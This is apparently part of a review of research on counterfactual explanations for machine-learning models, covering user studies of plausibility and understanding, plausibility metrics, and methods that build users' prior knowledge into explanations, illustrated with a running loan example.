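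Ratings of counterfactual images are also hard to interpret without ratings of real ones. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a program removed signs of disease from breast scans, and a radiologist rated the realism of real and altered scans without knowing which was which. Both often got middling scores of 2 or 3, so some of the altered scans' apparent lack of realism was probably already in the originals. The same could easily happen with mislabelled digits, many of which look strange before anyone edits them. A fair test of the students' drawings would have other people rate the original images as well as the edits by students and algorithms.

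## How people rate computed counterfactuals

Studies often conflate three favorable responses to a counterfactual: finding the altered case realistic, being satisfied with the explanation, and understanding the model better afterwards. The loan applicant might find the approved customer on record, (33, 5), realistic and still dislike an explanation that requires so much extra money. She would probably be satisfied with (36, 2), because it agrees with her belief that only income counts, but she would understand the bank's rule no better.

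### Realistic houses

Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021) tested realism most directly in *Capturing Users' Reality*. They wanted counterfactuals that are realistic, typical and suitable for explaining the case at hand. Their program minimises a weighted sum of the counterfactual's distance from the factual input and a penalty for low density, equal to one divided by the estimated density at the counterfactual.

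One study computed counterfactuals for a neural network that sorts German houses into eight price ranges. One house from 1958 needed renovation, had 163 square metres of living space and fell in the 200,000 to 350,000 euro range. According to the counterfactual, it would have fallen in the 600,000 to 800,000 euro range if it had been well kept, with 170 square metres, floor heating and two more parking spaces.

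For comparison, the researchers adapted Wachter and colleagues' method to also change categorical features such as heating type, then computed both kinds of counterfactual for 51 houses. The density-guided counterfactuals changed a median of six features, compared with three for the adapted method. By the simpler of two distance measures, they were farther from the factual house than the adapted method's counterfactuals in 92% of cases, with a median increase of 91%. Their estimated density was also higher in 98% of cases, with a median increase of about 550-fold.

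Forty-six students each rated ten houses for realism and typicality, from 0 to 3. Some of the houses were real, some were counterfactuals, and some were random mixtures that the researchers made by drawing each feature separately from the data. The table gives the average ratings.

| House | Realism | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Density-guided counterfactual | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Counterfactual from the adapted method | 1.50 | 1.12 |
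| Real house | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Random mixture | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The students rated the density-guided counterfactuals significantly more realistic (p < .01) and more typical (p < .05) than those from the adapted method. The effect sizes are 0.59 and 0.57. These appear to be the probability that a random rating of a density-guided counterfactual is higher than a random rating of one from the adapted method, with ties counting as half. On that scale 0.5 means no difference, so the effects are small. The tests seem to treat a student's ten ratings as independent, which may make the differences look more certain than they are.

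Real houses scored only 0.64 points higher for realism than random mixtures, so the students weren't especially good at recognising a real house. Counterfactuals from the adapted method scored 69% of the way from random mixtures to real houses, and the density-guided ones scored slightly above real houses. For typicality, the figures were 48% and 81%. Computational plausibility therefore seems to have helped, but counterfactuals that mainly stayed close to the original house were already fairly realistic.

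Density may not fully explain the result, because the researchers also gave their program some hand-written rules. For example, a house couldn't go directly from "ripe for demolition" to "mint condition". The students also rated only houses near their place of study, so they had local knowledge that many users lack. Lucas and Kemp's model predicts that people with this sort of knowledge will care more about what is typical than newcomers do.

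A more important limitation is that the students rated each altered house without seeing the original. They judged whether such a house could exist, whereas psychological plausibility is about whether the original house could have been that way. A house built in 1958 and one built in 1995 may look equally realistic, but it is hard to believe that the house built in 1958 could easily have been built in 1995 instead.

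In a second task, the students saw both houses and rated how far they agreed that the two differed "exactly in the variables that explain the difference in price". The density-guided counterfactual got the higher rating in 63% of pairs, but the students also agreed more strongly that it differed in too many variables in 63% of pairs. Neither result reaches the usual threshold for significance (Förster and colleagues report p < 0.1), so the evidence for suitability is much weaker than the evidence for realism.

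Students' answers to the suitability question also depend on what they already believe about house prices. If the network had learned a strange rule, such as adding 100,000 euros for a cellar, students would probably have given a poor rating to a counterfactual that revealed the rule. The question is therefore closer to a measure of Connell and Keane's fit with prior knowledge than to a test of whether people understood the network.

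*User-centric explainable AI* (Förster, Hühn and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same group, again found that people rated the density-guided counterfactuals as more realistic and typical than existing ones, and also as more feasible.

### Suggestions that people would accept

A counterfactual can describe a realistic person and still be useless as advice. In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) measured practicality by asking 135 people whether a suggestion was surprising, made sense and could be acted on. Each respondent read about a fictional person, Charlie. A model had predicted that Charlie would either earn less than $50,000 a year (69 respondents) or fail a school course (66 respondents).

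The respondents saw five suggestions from the CARE method, followed by one from Wachter and colleagues' method. CARE searches for counterfactuals that are near real cases and connected to them, which is a kind of computational plausibility. It also keeps correlated features consistent and applies restrictions on what may change, which in this study ruled out changing Charlie's race or gender or making Charlie younger.

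When respondents had to choose, 113 of them (84%) preferred CARE. For the other questions, the researchers give p values but no effect sizes. All the significant differences in the table favour CARE.

| Question | p, all respondents | p, income scenario only |
|---|---|---|
| How surprising are the changes? | .001 | .95 |
| How well does the method explain what has to change? | .002 | .2 |
| Is the number of suggestions right? | < .001 | .001 |
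| Is the variety of attributes right? | < .001 | .01 |
| Could Charlie realistically act on this? | < .001 | .5 |
| Do the suggestions make sense? | < .001 | .8 |

CARE did better on every question in the school scenario. In the income scenario, it did better only on the two questions about number and variety, where offering five suggestions instead of one naturally helped.

Spreitzer and colleagues think age may explain this. Wachter and colleagues' method often changed only Charlie's age. In the income scenario it made Charlie older, which happens to everyone without effort, but in the school scenario it made Charlie younger, which is impossible.

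A density constraint might well have allowed the suggestion that a student be slightly younger, since such a student is presumably ordinary in the data. CARE avoided it because of a rule against lowering anyone's age. If both methods had followed that rule, much of the difference might have disappeared. The study is therefore good evidence that people dislike impossible suggestions, but weak evidence that they like computationally plausible ones.

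The fixed order is another problem. Spreitzer and colleagues showed CARE first so that no other method would influence how people judged it. But everyone then judged the single suggestion after seeing five, so it may have looked meagre by comparison. A fairer test would show one suggestion from each method in random order.

Before seeing any suggestions, respondents in the study also picked the attributes they expected to have to change, and after each method they picked the ones that now seemed most important. The overlap between the two sets was somewhat higher for CARE, but not significantly so. CARE's suggestions were less surprising overall, but there is no clear sign that they matched people's expectations about which attributes matter.

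*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people choose the closest counterfactual. In a pilot study with 20 people, the counterfactual that participants preferred was the closest one in 63.81% of cases and the one with the fewest changes in 69.51%. If each choice was between two counterfactuals, guessing would have predicted the preferred one half the time, so both measures were better than chance but far from reliable.

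This doesn't mean that people wanted more typical cases instead, because Choudhury and colleagues generated their loan data by drawing each feature independently. As in the Alien Zoo, there were no typical combinations to prefer. Choices also depend on effort. An applicant may prefer asking for a smaller loan to improving her credit score because it is easier, without finding it more believable.

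Choudhury and colleagues mention a study by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima in which people gave poor ratings to counterfactuals chosen for being close to the original input and changing few features. The participants called them unrealistic or undesirable, but only the first complaint is about plausibility.

### Understanding the model

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested this ability with 236 people and a model that estimated Dutch house prices. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw no explanations, another saw scores for how much each feature had mattered, and the other two saw counterfactuals that would have lowered the estimate by 50,000 euros. One of these two groups saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw an interval counterfactual,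 which gives a range for each feature instead of a single value.

In the loan example, suppose the bank wants to give intervals 2,000 euros wide for income and savings, with every combination inside them qualifying for the loan. The lowest combination must score 40, so the midpoint must score 43. The nearest such midpoint is (31.8, 5.6), and the bank would write, "You would have got the loan with an income between 30,800 and 32,800 euros and savings between 4,600 and 6,600." This midpoint is 4.02 from the applicant's figures, compared with 2.68 for the closest counterfactual. An interval therefore requires a larger change, but gives people a better idea of what else would have worked.

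In the first 20 trials, participants saw a house, the model's estimate and the explanation, and guessed the true price. Compared with people who had no explanation, participants shown intervals made errors 0.164 standard deviations smaller (p < .05). The reduction was 0.123 with closest counterfactuals (p = .079) and 0.097 with feature scores (p = .163).

Röber and colleagues describe this as clear superiority for intervals. But the two kinds of counterfactual differ by only 0.04 standard deviations, and they acknowledge finding no significant differences between kinds of explanation. One result was just below the significance threshold and the other just above it, which doesn't show that one explanation was better.

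Guessing the true price also isn't a very good test of understanding the model. Participants could see the model's estimate, so they could improve just by moving their guesses towards it.

The next 20 trials were a better test because participants had to guess both the true price and the model's estimate before seeing the estimate and its explanation. No group did significantly better than the others on either guess, so any benefit people got from the explanations in the first part didn't measurably help them predict the model's estimates.

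For the last 30 houses, participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the model. Those who had seen intervals chose the model significantly more often than those without explanations (p < .01), but the difference was not significant when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Suffian and colleagues had also found that players relied more on one method's suggestions than on another's. Greater reliance is useful if people choose the model when it is likely to be right, but it can also mean that an explanation has made them less critical.

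Röber and colleagues set only basic limits on both kinds of counterfactual, such as at least one bathroom and no construction date in the future. They didn't require either kind to lie in a dense region of the data, so these results don't favour computational plausibility over closeness. The experiment does show that an explanation can change how much people rely on a model without making them noticeably better at predicting its output.

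Röber and colleagues see a similar pattern in earlier research. Studies fairly consistently find that people consider counterfactual explanations useful or satisfying, but objective tests of understanding give mixed results. Performance can also differ when ratings barely do. In the Alien Zoo, the closest group ended with larger packs, although both groups rated their feedback about equally.

### Metrics as stand-ins for people

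Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, so most researchers rely on plausibility metrics. Keane and colleagues objected in 2021 that there was no evidence these metrics could stand in for human judgement. They reviewed 100 methods and found that only seven had been compared with another method in a user study.

They also noticed that the usual argument is circular. A researcher assumes that a counterfactual is plausible if it lies within the data distribution, shows that a new method produces such counterfactuals, and concludes that the method is plausible. The results may be correct, but they can't support the initial assumption. Keane and colleagues made the same complaint about distance. They knew of no user studies showing which distance measure, if any, matches how far apart two cases seem to people.

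Keane and colleagues wanted researchers to test whether people can spot out-of-distribution counterfactuals at all. Förster and colleagues' random mixtures suggest that people can, at least to some extent, when they know the domain. Keane and colleagues also wrote that human ratings had provided no evidence that plausible counterfactuals are more similar to the facts. Stanley and colleagues had already found a correlation between plausibility and similarity, but for events that people imagined in their own pasts, so the objection still applied to computed explanations.

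Liedeker and colleagues tested the metrics on 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, on poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They computed all the counterfactuals with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method. Each of 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

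The next table shows how the ratings correlated with distance from the factual input and with three measures of fit with the data. One of these measures, the trust score, is the counterfactual's distance from the nearest other class divided by its distance from the class the model assigned to it, so a score of 2 means the other class is twice as far away. The first column uses the average of all five ratings. The ranges in the other columns cover several ratings and several metrics, and a dash means Liedeker and colleagues don't single out that metric for that dataset.

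| Metric | All datasets | Mushrooms | Obesity | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the factual input | between −0.1 and 0.1 | −0.38 to −0.64 | – | weak, not significant |
| Distance from the training data | between −0.1 and 0.1 | −0.38 to −0.64 | – | weak, not significant |
| Oracle score | between −0.1 and 0.1 | – | – | weak, not significant |
| Trust score | 0.307 | – | 0.37 to 0.52 | weak, not significant |

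Only the trust score had a significant correlation across all the datasets (p = .004), and it accounts for only about 9% of the variance. A metric that seems useful on the mushroom dataset may be useless on the heart disease dataset.

The direction of the correlations is less clear. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number meant approval. This interpretation is right only if the researchers reversed the scale first, and they don't mention doing so.

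The table of average ratings suggests that the scale was not reversed, at least for the averages. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, compared with 2.18 for satisfaction. On the original scale, this means that people found the explanations more understandable than satisfying, as one would expect. On a reversed scale, understandability would have been the worst-rated quality.

If the correlations use the same numbers, they mean the opposite of what the paper reports. People would then have preferred larger changes to the mushrooms, and counterfactuals that fitted their new class better would have got worse ratings overall. The raw data would settle this quickly. Until someone checks, the correlations are better evidence of how strongly the metrics relate to ratings than of what people like.

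The mushroom results don't help to choose between closeness and fit with the data, because both distances correlated with ratings in the same direction. This makes sense for a large categorical dataset, where a real mushroom with only one or two features changed will usually still resemble some other real mushroom.

The true relationships could also be stronger than the measured ones. The average plausibility ratings of the 85 explanations varied little, with a standard deviation of only 0.28 points, and some of that variation was noise. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9, which is a guess, averaging 24 of them would leave an error of about 0.18 points. Noise would then make up more than 40% of the variance in the averages, and even a perfect metric would reach a correlation of only about 0.75.

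The prototype method is also designed to keep every counterfactual close to the factual input and typical of its new class, so a set that included more extreme failures might have shown stronger correlations. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues reasonably argue that a metric has to do roughly that well to replace human judgement. Their results are strong evidence against using any one of these metrics as a general substitute for people, but they don't rule out a moderate relationship.

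Some of the patterns in individual datasets may also be false positives. Seven metrics, six ratings (including the average) and three datasets make 126 correlations, and we would expect about six of them to be significant by chance.

### Combining the metrics

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether metrics that are weak individually work better together. They tried all 127 combinations of their seven metrics in five kinds of predictive model and scored each by its R² on explanations it had not been trained on. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is as good as always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

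The average R² was −1.253 for linear regression and −0.474 for random forests, which did best. For satisfaction ratings on heart disease, for example, 95 of the 127 random forests predicted better than guessing the average rating, but usually not by much. Their mean R² was 0.067. The best one used three metrics and reached 0.33, and results got worse with more than three or four metrics.

The data are too limited to support Liedeker and colleagues' interpretation that the metrics don't provide complementary information. Each model learned from only 20 to 24 explanations, and a linear regression with seven metrics has to estimate eight numbers from them. Such a model will often do badly on new cases even if every metric contains useful information. The best score, 0.33, is the highest of 127 attempts, so it probably overstates how well those three metrics perform. The practical conclusion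 is still sound, because nobody has shown that reporting more metrics gives a better idea of what people think.

The ratings themselves may be part of the problem. People's answers to the five questions were so strongly correlated that a single underlying dimension accounted for 74% of the variance. Liedeker and colleagues interpret this as one coherent notion of quality. Participants may instead have formed a general impression of each explanation and based all five answers on it. If so, the plausibility question measured satisfaction almost as much as believability, and a metric that tracked only believability would have predicted the answers poorly.

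### Training language models to predict ratings

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict human ratings from the text of an explanation, instead of combining formulas. They wrote 30 scenarios based on the output of counterfactual algorithms and changed some to get a wide range of quality. Some scenarios suggested lowering a person's level of education, for example, or changing two connected features in conflicting directions.

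The researchers had 206 people rate every scenario on eight qualities and excluded ten people for careless answers. Two of the qualities are close to plausibility: feasibility (whether the suggested actions are practical and realistic) and trust (whether the changes would bring about the desired outcome). The researchers averaged the ratings, sorted them into low, medium and high, and had the models predict the category.

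The models were tested in two ways. The easier test used scenarios from the training data, where they had appeared with ratings of other qualities, and the harder test used new scenarios. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 70B, the best model on the harder test, before and after training.

| Rating | Familiar scenarios, before / after | New scenarios, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 67% / 96% | 50% / 88% |
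| Feasibility | 79% / 96% | 54% / 67% |
| Trust | 50% / 67% | 50% / 50% |
| Completeness | 33% / 83% | 33% / 75% |
| Understandability | 54% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
| All eight qualities | 57% / 85% | 59% / 81% |

The two studies are hard to compare, so the overall accuracy of 81% on new scenarios may be less impressive than it looks next to the metrics. Domnich and colleagues deliberately included some very bad explanations, which are easier to recognise than small differences between good ones. Their harder test had only six hand-picked scenarios, so each percentage for a single quality depends on six answers.

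Random guessing, which would be right a third of the time, is too easy a standard for some qualities. Average understandability ratings ranged only from 3.92 to 5.58 out of 6, because the researchers tried to word every scenario clearly. A model could do very well on this quality just by learning that people usually understand the wording.

The results for feasibility and trust are less encouraging. Accuracy for feasibility fell from 96% on familiar scenarios to 67% on new ones, which suggests that seeing the scenario in training had helped a lot. For trust, training made no difference on new scenarios. The model therefore learned to predict people's satisfaction with a suggestion better than whether they would find it realistic or believe it would work. These language models are old, and a current one might do better, but finding out would require a larger set of scenarios.

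A predictor like this has an advantage over a density estimate because a language model has general knowledge. It may account for the fact that nobody can change their place of birth, even if people born elsewhere are common in the data. This makes it more like Connell and Keane's program than a distance measure. It can also quickly estimate how a similar group of people would rate similar explanations.

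A model that predicts people's ratings can't establish why they give them. It may predict low satisfaction because a change is unrealistic or unfair, or because the explanation is short, and the label is the same in each case. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses the same data to examine how the other qualities predict satisfaction. This analysis is informative about people's judgements, but, as Liedeker and colleagues point out, it requires human ratings as input, so it can't replace asking people.

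The predictor's scores also can't show that an explanation improves understanding, because respondents rated only whether they understood the phrasing and never had to predict what a model would do. Some of the altered scenarios no longer described any model's real behaviour. An invented explanation could get high ratings from people and a high predicted score.

Domnich and colleagues suggest using the predictor to compare algorithms and perhaps to guide their search. They warn that guiding the search this way could produce counterfactuals that score well with the predictor but not with people. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives the top rating to 10% of mediocre counterfactuals, and a program generates 100 candidates, of which only two are good. About twelve candidates would then get the top rating, including the two good ones and about ten mediocre ones.

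Separate models trained on four individual participants were about 90% accurate for three of them and 66% accurate for the fourth, so some people's ratings seem much harder to predict than others'. But even a perfect model of one person's ratings could mislead that person. For example, a program trained on the loan applicant's ratings might learn to keep confirming her false belief about income.

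## Putting the user's expectations into the algorithm

A program can ask people what they know before it chooses an explanation, instead of predicting how they will rate it. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, give the example of a patient at risk of diabetes. An ordinary counterfactual for this patient might be to lower their blood sugar by 0.5 grams per litre and increase their carbohydrate by 50 grams. That means little to someone who thinks in terms of exercise and weight, so Jeyasothy and colleagues want the program to suggest running 30 minutes longer and losing 2 kilograms instead.

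### A penalty for unfamiliar changes

Their method, KICE, starts with a set E of features that the user knows. Among the inputs x′ that change the model's output, it looks for the one with the lowest value of

‖x′ − x‖² + λ Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

where the sum covers only the features that are *not* in E. The first term is the squared straight-line distance from the factual input. The second counts changes to unfamiliar features a second time, with weight λ. KICE doesn't ban these changes, because the familiar features may not be enough to change the output.

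The loan applicant thinks that only income counts, so suppose she names it as the one feature she knows. If the counterfactual adds a to her income and b to her savings, the program minimises a² + (1 + λ)b² subject to a + 2b = 6, the condition for reaching the bank's threshold. The solution is a = 6(1 + λ)/(5 + λ) and b = 12/(5 + λ).

| λ | Explanation | Distance from the factual input (30, 2) | Distance from her expectation (36, 2) |
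|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (31.2, 4.4) | 2.68 | 5.37 |
| 1 | (32, 4) | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| 7 | (34, 3) | 4.12 | 2.24 |
| 19 | (35, 2.5) | 5.02 | 1.12 |

When λ is 0, she gets the closest counterfactual. As λ rises, the explanation moves further from the facts and closer to (36, 2), the explanation she expected.

The effect of a given weight is hard to predict. Here, raising λ from 0 to 1 adds 800 euros to the suggested income, while raising it from 7 to 19 adds only 1,000. *Génération d'explications post-hoc personnalisées* (Jeyasothy, 2024), a doctoral thesis that develops the method, shows that the answer can also jump. In one test case it barely moved until λ reached 1.2, and by 1.5 it had switched to a quite different counterfactual. The answer would also jump here if the bank approved anyone with an income of at least 36 or savings of at least 5. The penalty would be 36 for the income route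 and 9(1 + λ) for the savings route, so the answer would switch from savings to income at λ = 3, and no weight would produce a compromise.

Jeyasothy and colleagues tested KICE on three standard datasets. The table gives the average squared distance from the factual input, then how much of that distance comes from unfamiliar features.

| Dataset | Closest counterfactual | KICE | Familiar features only |
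|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 0.32 / 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.08 | 1.48 / 0 |
| Boston house prices | 1.48 / 0.70 | 1.72 / 0.13 | 2.26 / 0 |
| Breast cancer | 8.82 / 7.27 | 10.74 / 1.25 | 22.42 / 0 |

On the breast cancer data, KICE cut the change to unfamiliar features by 83% and increased the total change by only 22%. Changing only familiar features required a far larger total change, and it couldn't alter the output at all in 11% of the breast cancer cases and 20% of the half-moons cases. The averages exclude these failures.

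These results show that a compromise often sacrifices little. The users were simulated, so the results don't show that anyone would find the compromise easier to believe. To decide what the users knew, the researchers trained a small decision tree on the data and took the features it used. The simulated users therefore always knew features that help to predict the outcome, whereas a real user may know only features that the model ignores.

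The set E also describes a person's expectations in little detail. If the applicant who had just paid for a boiler names both income and savings, the penalty disappears and she gets the closest counterfactual, because E cannot record that savings of 5 are normal for her.

Another version in the thesis, rKICE, uses richer knowledge, expressed as rules. One simulated user believes that a district in a certain part of California is cheap if its houses are older than 13 years and its residents' incomes are low. This rule has four conditions, two of which concern location. The model predicts otherwise, so rKICE looks for a counterfactual that meets the rule's conditions. The closest counterfactual broke all four, while rKICE's broke two and increased the squared distance only from 0.38 to 0.40. Meeting all four would have increased it to 1.40.

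But Jeyasothy had to make the rules artificially narrow for this test. With the original rules, the closest counterfactual already met the user's conditions, so rKICE had nothing to improve. This may also be common in practice, because a small change to a case will often leave it within the range a rule describes.

### Paths through the data and expected directions

Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, takes a different approach. The method, CoDiCE, minimises

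prediction loss + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · number of changed features + λ₃ · (1 − directional coherence)

For numerical features, the distance is a diffusion distance, which treats two points as close if many short hops between real cases connect them. Imagine someone who wanders at random from each case to its neighbours. If p(x | z) is the probability of getting from case z to case x in a fixed number of steps, then

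D(x, y)² = Σ (p(x | z) − p(y | z))² / φ(z)

where the sum runs over all cases z, and φ(z) is the share of time a very long walk spends at z.

For example, suppose four cases lie on a line at −2, 0, 1 and 2. At each step, the walker picks left or right with equal probability and moves one unit that way if there is a case there. Otherwise it stays put. All four cases then have φ = 0.25. A two-step walk from 0 ends at 0 half the time, and at 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each. A walk from 2 ends at 2 half the time, and at 0 and 1 a quarter of the time each. A walk from −2 always stays there. The diffusion distance from 0 is therefore 0.71 to the case at 2 but 2.35 to the case at −2, although both are two units away in a straight line. From 0, a counterfactual at 2 would seem more reachable than one at −2 because there is already a case halfway, at 1.

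This is still computational plausibility. It depends on the data and would be the same for every user. Expectations enter only through directional coherence, which compares the direction in which each feature moves with the direction that should help. One of Domnich's examples is an explanation that tells an applicant to raise their own income while their co-applicant's income falls. The model might well approve such a case, but most people would find the second change baffling. The score is

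(1/n) Σ sgn((x*ᵢ − xᵢ)(x′ᵢ − xᵢ))

where n is the number of features, x*ᵢ is the counterfactual's value for feature i, and x′ᵢ is a value in the expected direction. A feature adds 1 if it moves the expected way and subtracts 1 if it moves the other way. By this formula an unchanged feature adds nothing, so a counterfactual that changed two features out of ten could score at most 0.2. Published scores go up to 0.98, even for methods that change few features, so the software probably counts unchanged features as coherent.

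Users can state the expected directions themselves. If they don't, CoDiCE takes them from the model by checking which way each feature moves the prediction on its own. A high score then means that the explanation matches the model's separate responses to each feature, which might differ from what a person expects. Directions are also a coarse kind of expectation. If an applicant says that more income and more savings should both help, the program still has no basis for choosing (31.2, 4.4) over (33, 5).

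Domnich compared CoDiCE with several other methods, including Growing Spheres, which simply searches outwards for the closest counterfactual. Each cell below shows the share of counterfactuals that changed the output, the diffusion distance (lower is better) and the directional coherence (higher is better).

| Method | Diabetes | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| CoDiCE with diffusion distance | 100% / 0.38 / 0.64 | 60% / 2.87 / 0.78 |
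| CoDiCE with weighted L1 distance | 100% / 0.72 / 0.76 | 60% / 2.62 / 0.67 |
| DiCE | 54% / 1.62 / 0.68 | 46% / 2.13 / 0.72 |
| FACE | 70% / 1.64 / 0.72 | 63% / 2.91 / 0.74 |
| Prototype method | 26% / 2.18 / 0.84 | 31% / 4.72 / 0.79 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% / 0.67 / 0.57 | 100% / 2.25 / 0.58 |

The diabetes results mostly favour CoDiCE, but the breast cancer results don't. On the breast cancer data, the version of CoDiCE that minimises diffusion distance produced larger diffusion distances than Growing Spheres, DiCE and CoDiCE's L1 version. CoDiCE didn't have the highest coherence on either dataset, though the prototype method's lead comes from the minority of cases it solved. CoDiCE did better on two datasets with mixed features, about credit and criminal reoffending, where it always changed the output and had the highest coherence.

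Domnich acknowledges that the measures favour a method designed to optimise them, and that user studies would be a better test. Industry partners in energy and online retail found the explanations useful, according to the thesis, but the human ratings that Domnich and colleagues collected don't compare CoDiCE with other methods. So there is some evidence that the algorithm produces explanations with the properties it optimises, but hardly any that people find them more believable.

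### Letting users adjust the explanation

A program can avoid modelling users' expectations by letting people change the search themselves. Suffian and colleagues did this in their version of the Alien Zoo, and found that explanations from UFCE improved players' understanding and trust. But no group received counterfactuals without having a say in them, so the comparison with players who saw no explanations can't separate the effect of having a say from the effect of getting an explanation.

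Kölmel, Becker and colleagues ran a 2026 laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe, reported in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. They gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a model used five features, named only A to E. Three of the features affected the outcome and two didn't. All the students could choose among ten cases and request new sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group always got the same settings, and another got random settings each time. The third group had sliders that made each feature more or less likely to change, or excluded it.

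| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, tested (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Understanding, self-reported (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

The groups did not differ significantly in tested understanding or satisfaction. People with control explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they were more frustrated than both other groups and felt they understood less than the fixed group. Mental demand was significantly lower with fixed settings than in the other two groups, so some of the extra effort may have come from the settings changing rather than from having to control them.

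The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effect of control, compared with fixed settings, between a loss of 1.2 points on the test and a gain of 0.6 (95% interval). Scores were also fairly high in every group, which left less room for improvement.

In one part of the test, participants had to say which change would reverse the model's output, which is the closest to what a counterfactual is meant to teach. The paper reports averages above 2 for this part, which had only two questions, so the figures were probably swapped with those for another part. If so, the group with control did best on these questions (1.57, against 1.41 and 1.38), but the difference was not significant.

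Kölmel and colleagues used unnamed features to keep prior beliefs out of the experiment. This made it a clean test of control, but its results are a poor guide to what happens when people have expectations to express. Someone who knows about mortgages could use the sliders to ask a question they care about, but people have no expectations about an unnamed feature. Participants with control excluded features about a third of the time, which the researchers interpret as a way of making the task manageable. The researchers suggest guiding users more, with sensible default settings and short notes on what each adjustment helps to test.

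### Finding out what people expect

KICE and rKICE need the user's knowledge in a form that a program can use. Jeyasothy assumes that users have already supplied it, and discusses how to collect it only as future work. The simplest method is to show people a list of the model's features and ask them to tick some. This is tedious when there are many features, and it is ambiguous, since people might tick the features they understand, the ones they can change, or the ones they think affect the decision. KICE penalizes changes to ticked features less than changes to other features, so a loan applicant who ticks "age" because she understands it may be told that she would have got the loan if she were older.

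For rules, Jeyasothy suggests showing people a series of cases and asking them to classify each one and give their reasons. The program could choose the cases so that a few cover most of the possibilities, but it would have to check for contradictory answers.

People also have to say how much their knowledge should count. Few could choose a value of λ, so another method in the thesis limits how far the explanation may depart from the facts and from the user's knowledge. The program could find each limit by asking people to compare pairs of counterfactuals. If a limit lies between 0 and 1 and every answer halves the range, seven comparisons locate it to within 0.01. That is a lot to ask of someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan, and the search works only if their answers are consistent.

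One person's answers won't apply well to another, and they can quickly go out of date. Suppose the applicant sees the explanation (34, 3) and realises that savings matter. If the program then adds savings to E, her next explanation will be the closest counterfactual. Otherwise, her explanations will still be based on a belief she no longer holds.

### Surprises that an explanation should reveal

Even perfect information about expectations could make explanations worse. Suppose the bank's model has picked up an odd pattern and adds 3 points for each extra credit card. The closest counterfactual for the applicant now adds one card, 600 euros of income and 1,200 euros of savings. If she has named income and savings as the features she knows, KICE drops the card once λ exceeds 4.4, and she gets (31.2, 4.4) instead. CoDiCE could do the same if she had told it that more cards should count against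 her. The new explanation is true and easier to accept, but it no longer reveals that the model adds points for extra cards.

rKICE has a related gap. Jeyasothy assumes that people don't need another explanation when their own rule already predicts the model's decision. But the applicant could predict her refusal while wrongly blaming her income alone.

Jeyasothy warns that personalised explanations can be used to manipulate people, because an explanation built on what they already know wins their trust. One safeguard is that KICE accepts only counterfactuals that change the model's output. Explanations that list how much each feature matters lack this protection. *A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to such lists with KISM, a method that gives more weight to familiar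 features. In the thesis's tests on breast cancer data, KISM nearly tripled a penalty that mainly measures how badly the explanation matches the model, from 9.45 to 26.32. Jeyasothy therefore wants researchers to measure fidelity to the model and fit with the user separately.

Another safeguard is to check whether the user and the model agree before personalising anything. Jeyasothy proposes three tests, and in the original loan example they give different results:

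- The user and the model rely on the same features. This test would catch the applicant's mistake, because savings matter to the bank and she left them out.
- Some counterfactual changes only familiar features. This test would miss it, because (36, 2) exists.
- That counterfactual is also close to the factual input. This test would probably catch it, since (36, 2) is more than twice as far away as the closest counterfactual.

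If they disagree, the program could teach the user something new before offering another explanation.

Domnich replies that explanations have different purposes. Developers looking for faults in a model need to see its odd patterns, while applicants need advice they can follow. CoDiCE's weights can be set to zero when a term isn't wanted. But an applicant may also want to know whether the bank treated her fairly, and for that she needs to see the odd patterns.

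Jeyasothy and colleagues also describe the opposite use of the same knowledge. An expert may name the features they already understand because they want to learn about the others, so the program should penalise changes to *familiar* features. If the applicant names income and the penalty is large, this version would give her (30, 5) instead of (36, 2). Naming income isn't enough to show which version she needs. The thesis develops algorithms only for the version that favours familiar features.

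When the user's needs are unknown, Jeyasothy suggests offering several clearly different explanations. The applicant might see (31.2, 4.4) and (36, 2) together. The second matches her belief, and the first shows her that 2,400 euros of savings can replace 4,800 euros of income. If she assumes that the bank adds up weighted amounts, she can work out that savings count double. Jeyasothy tested none of these methods on people, so we don't know whether real applicants would make that inference.
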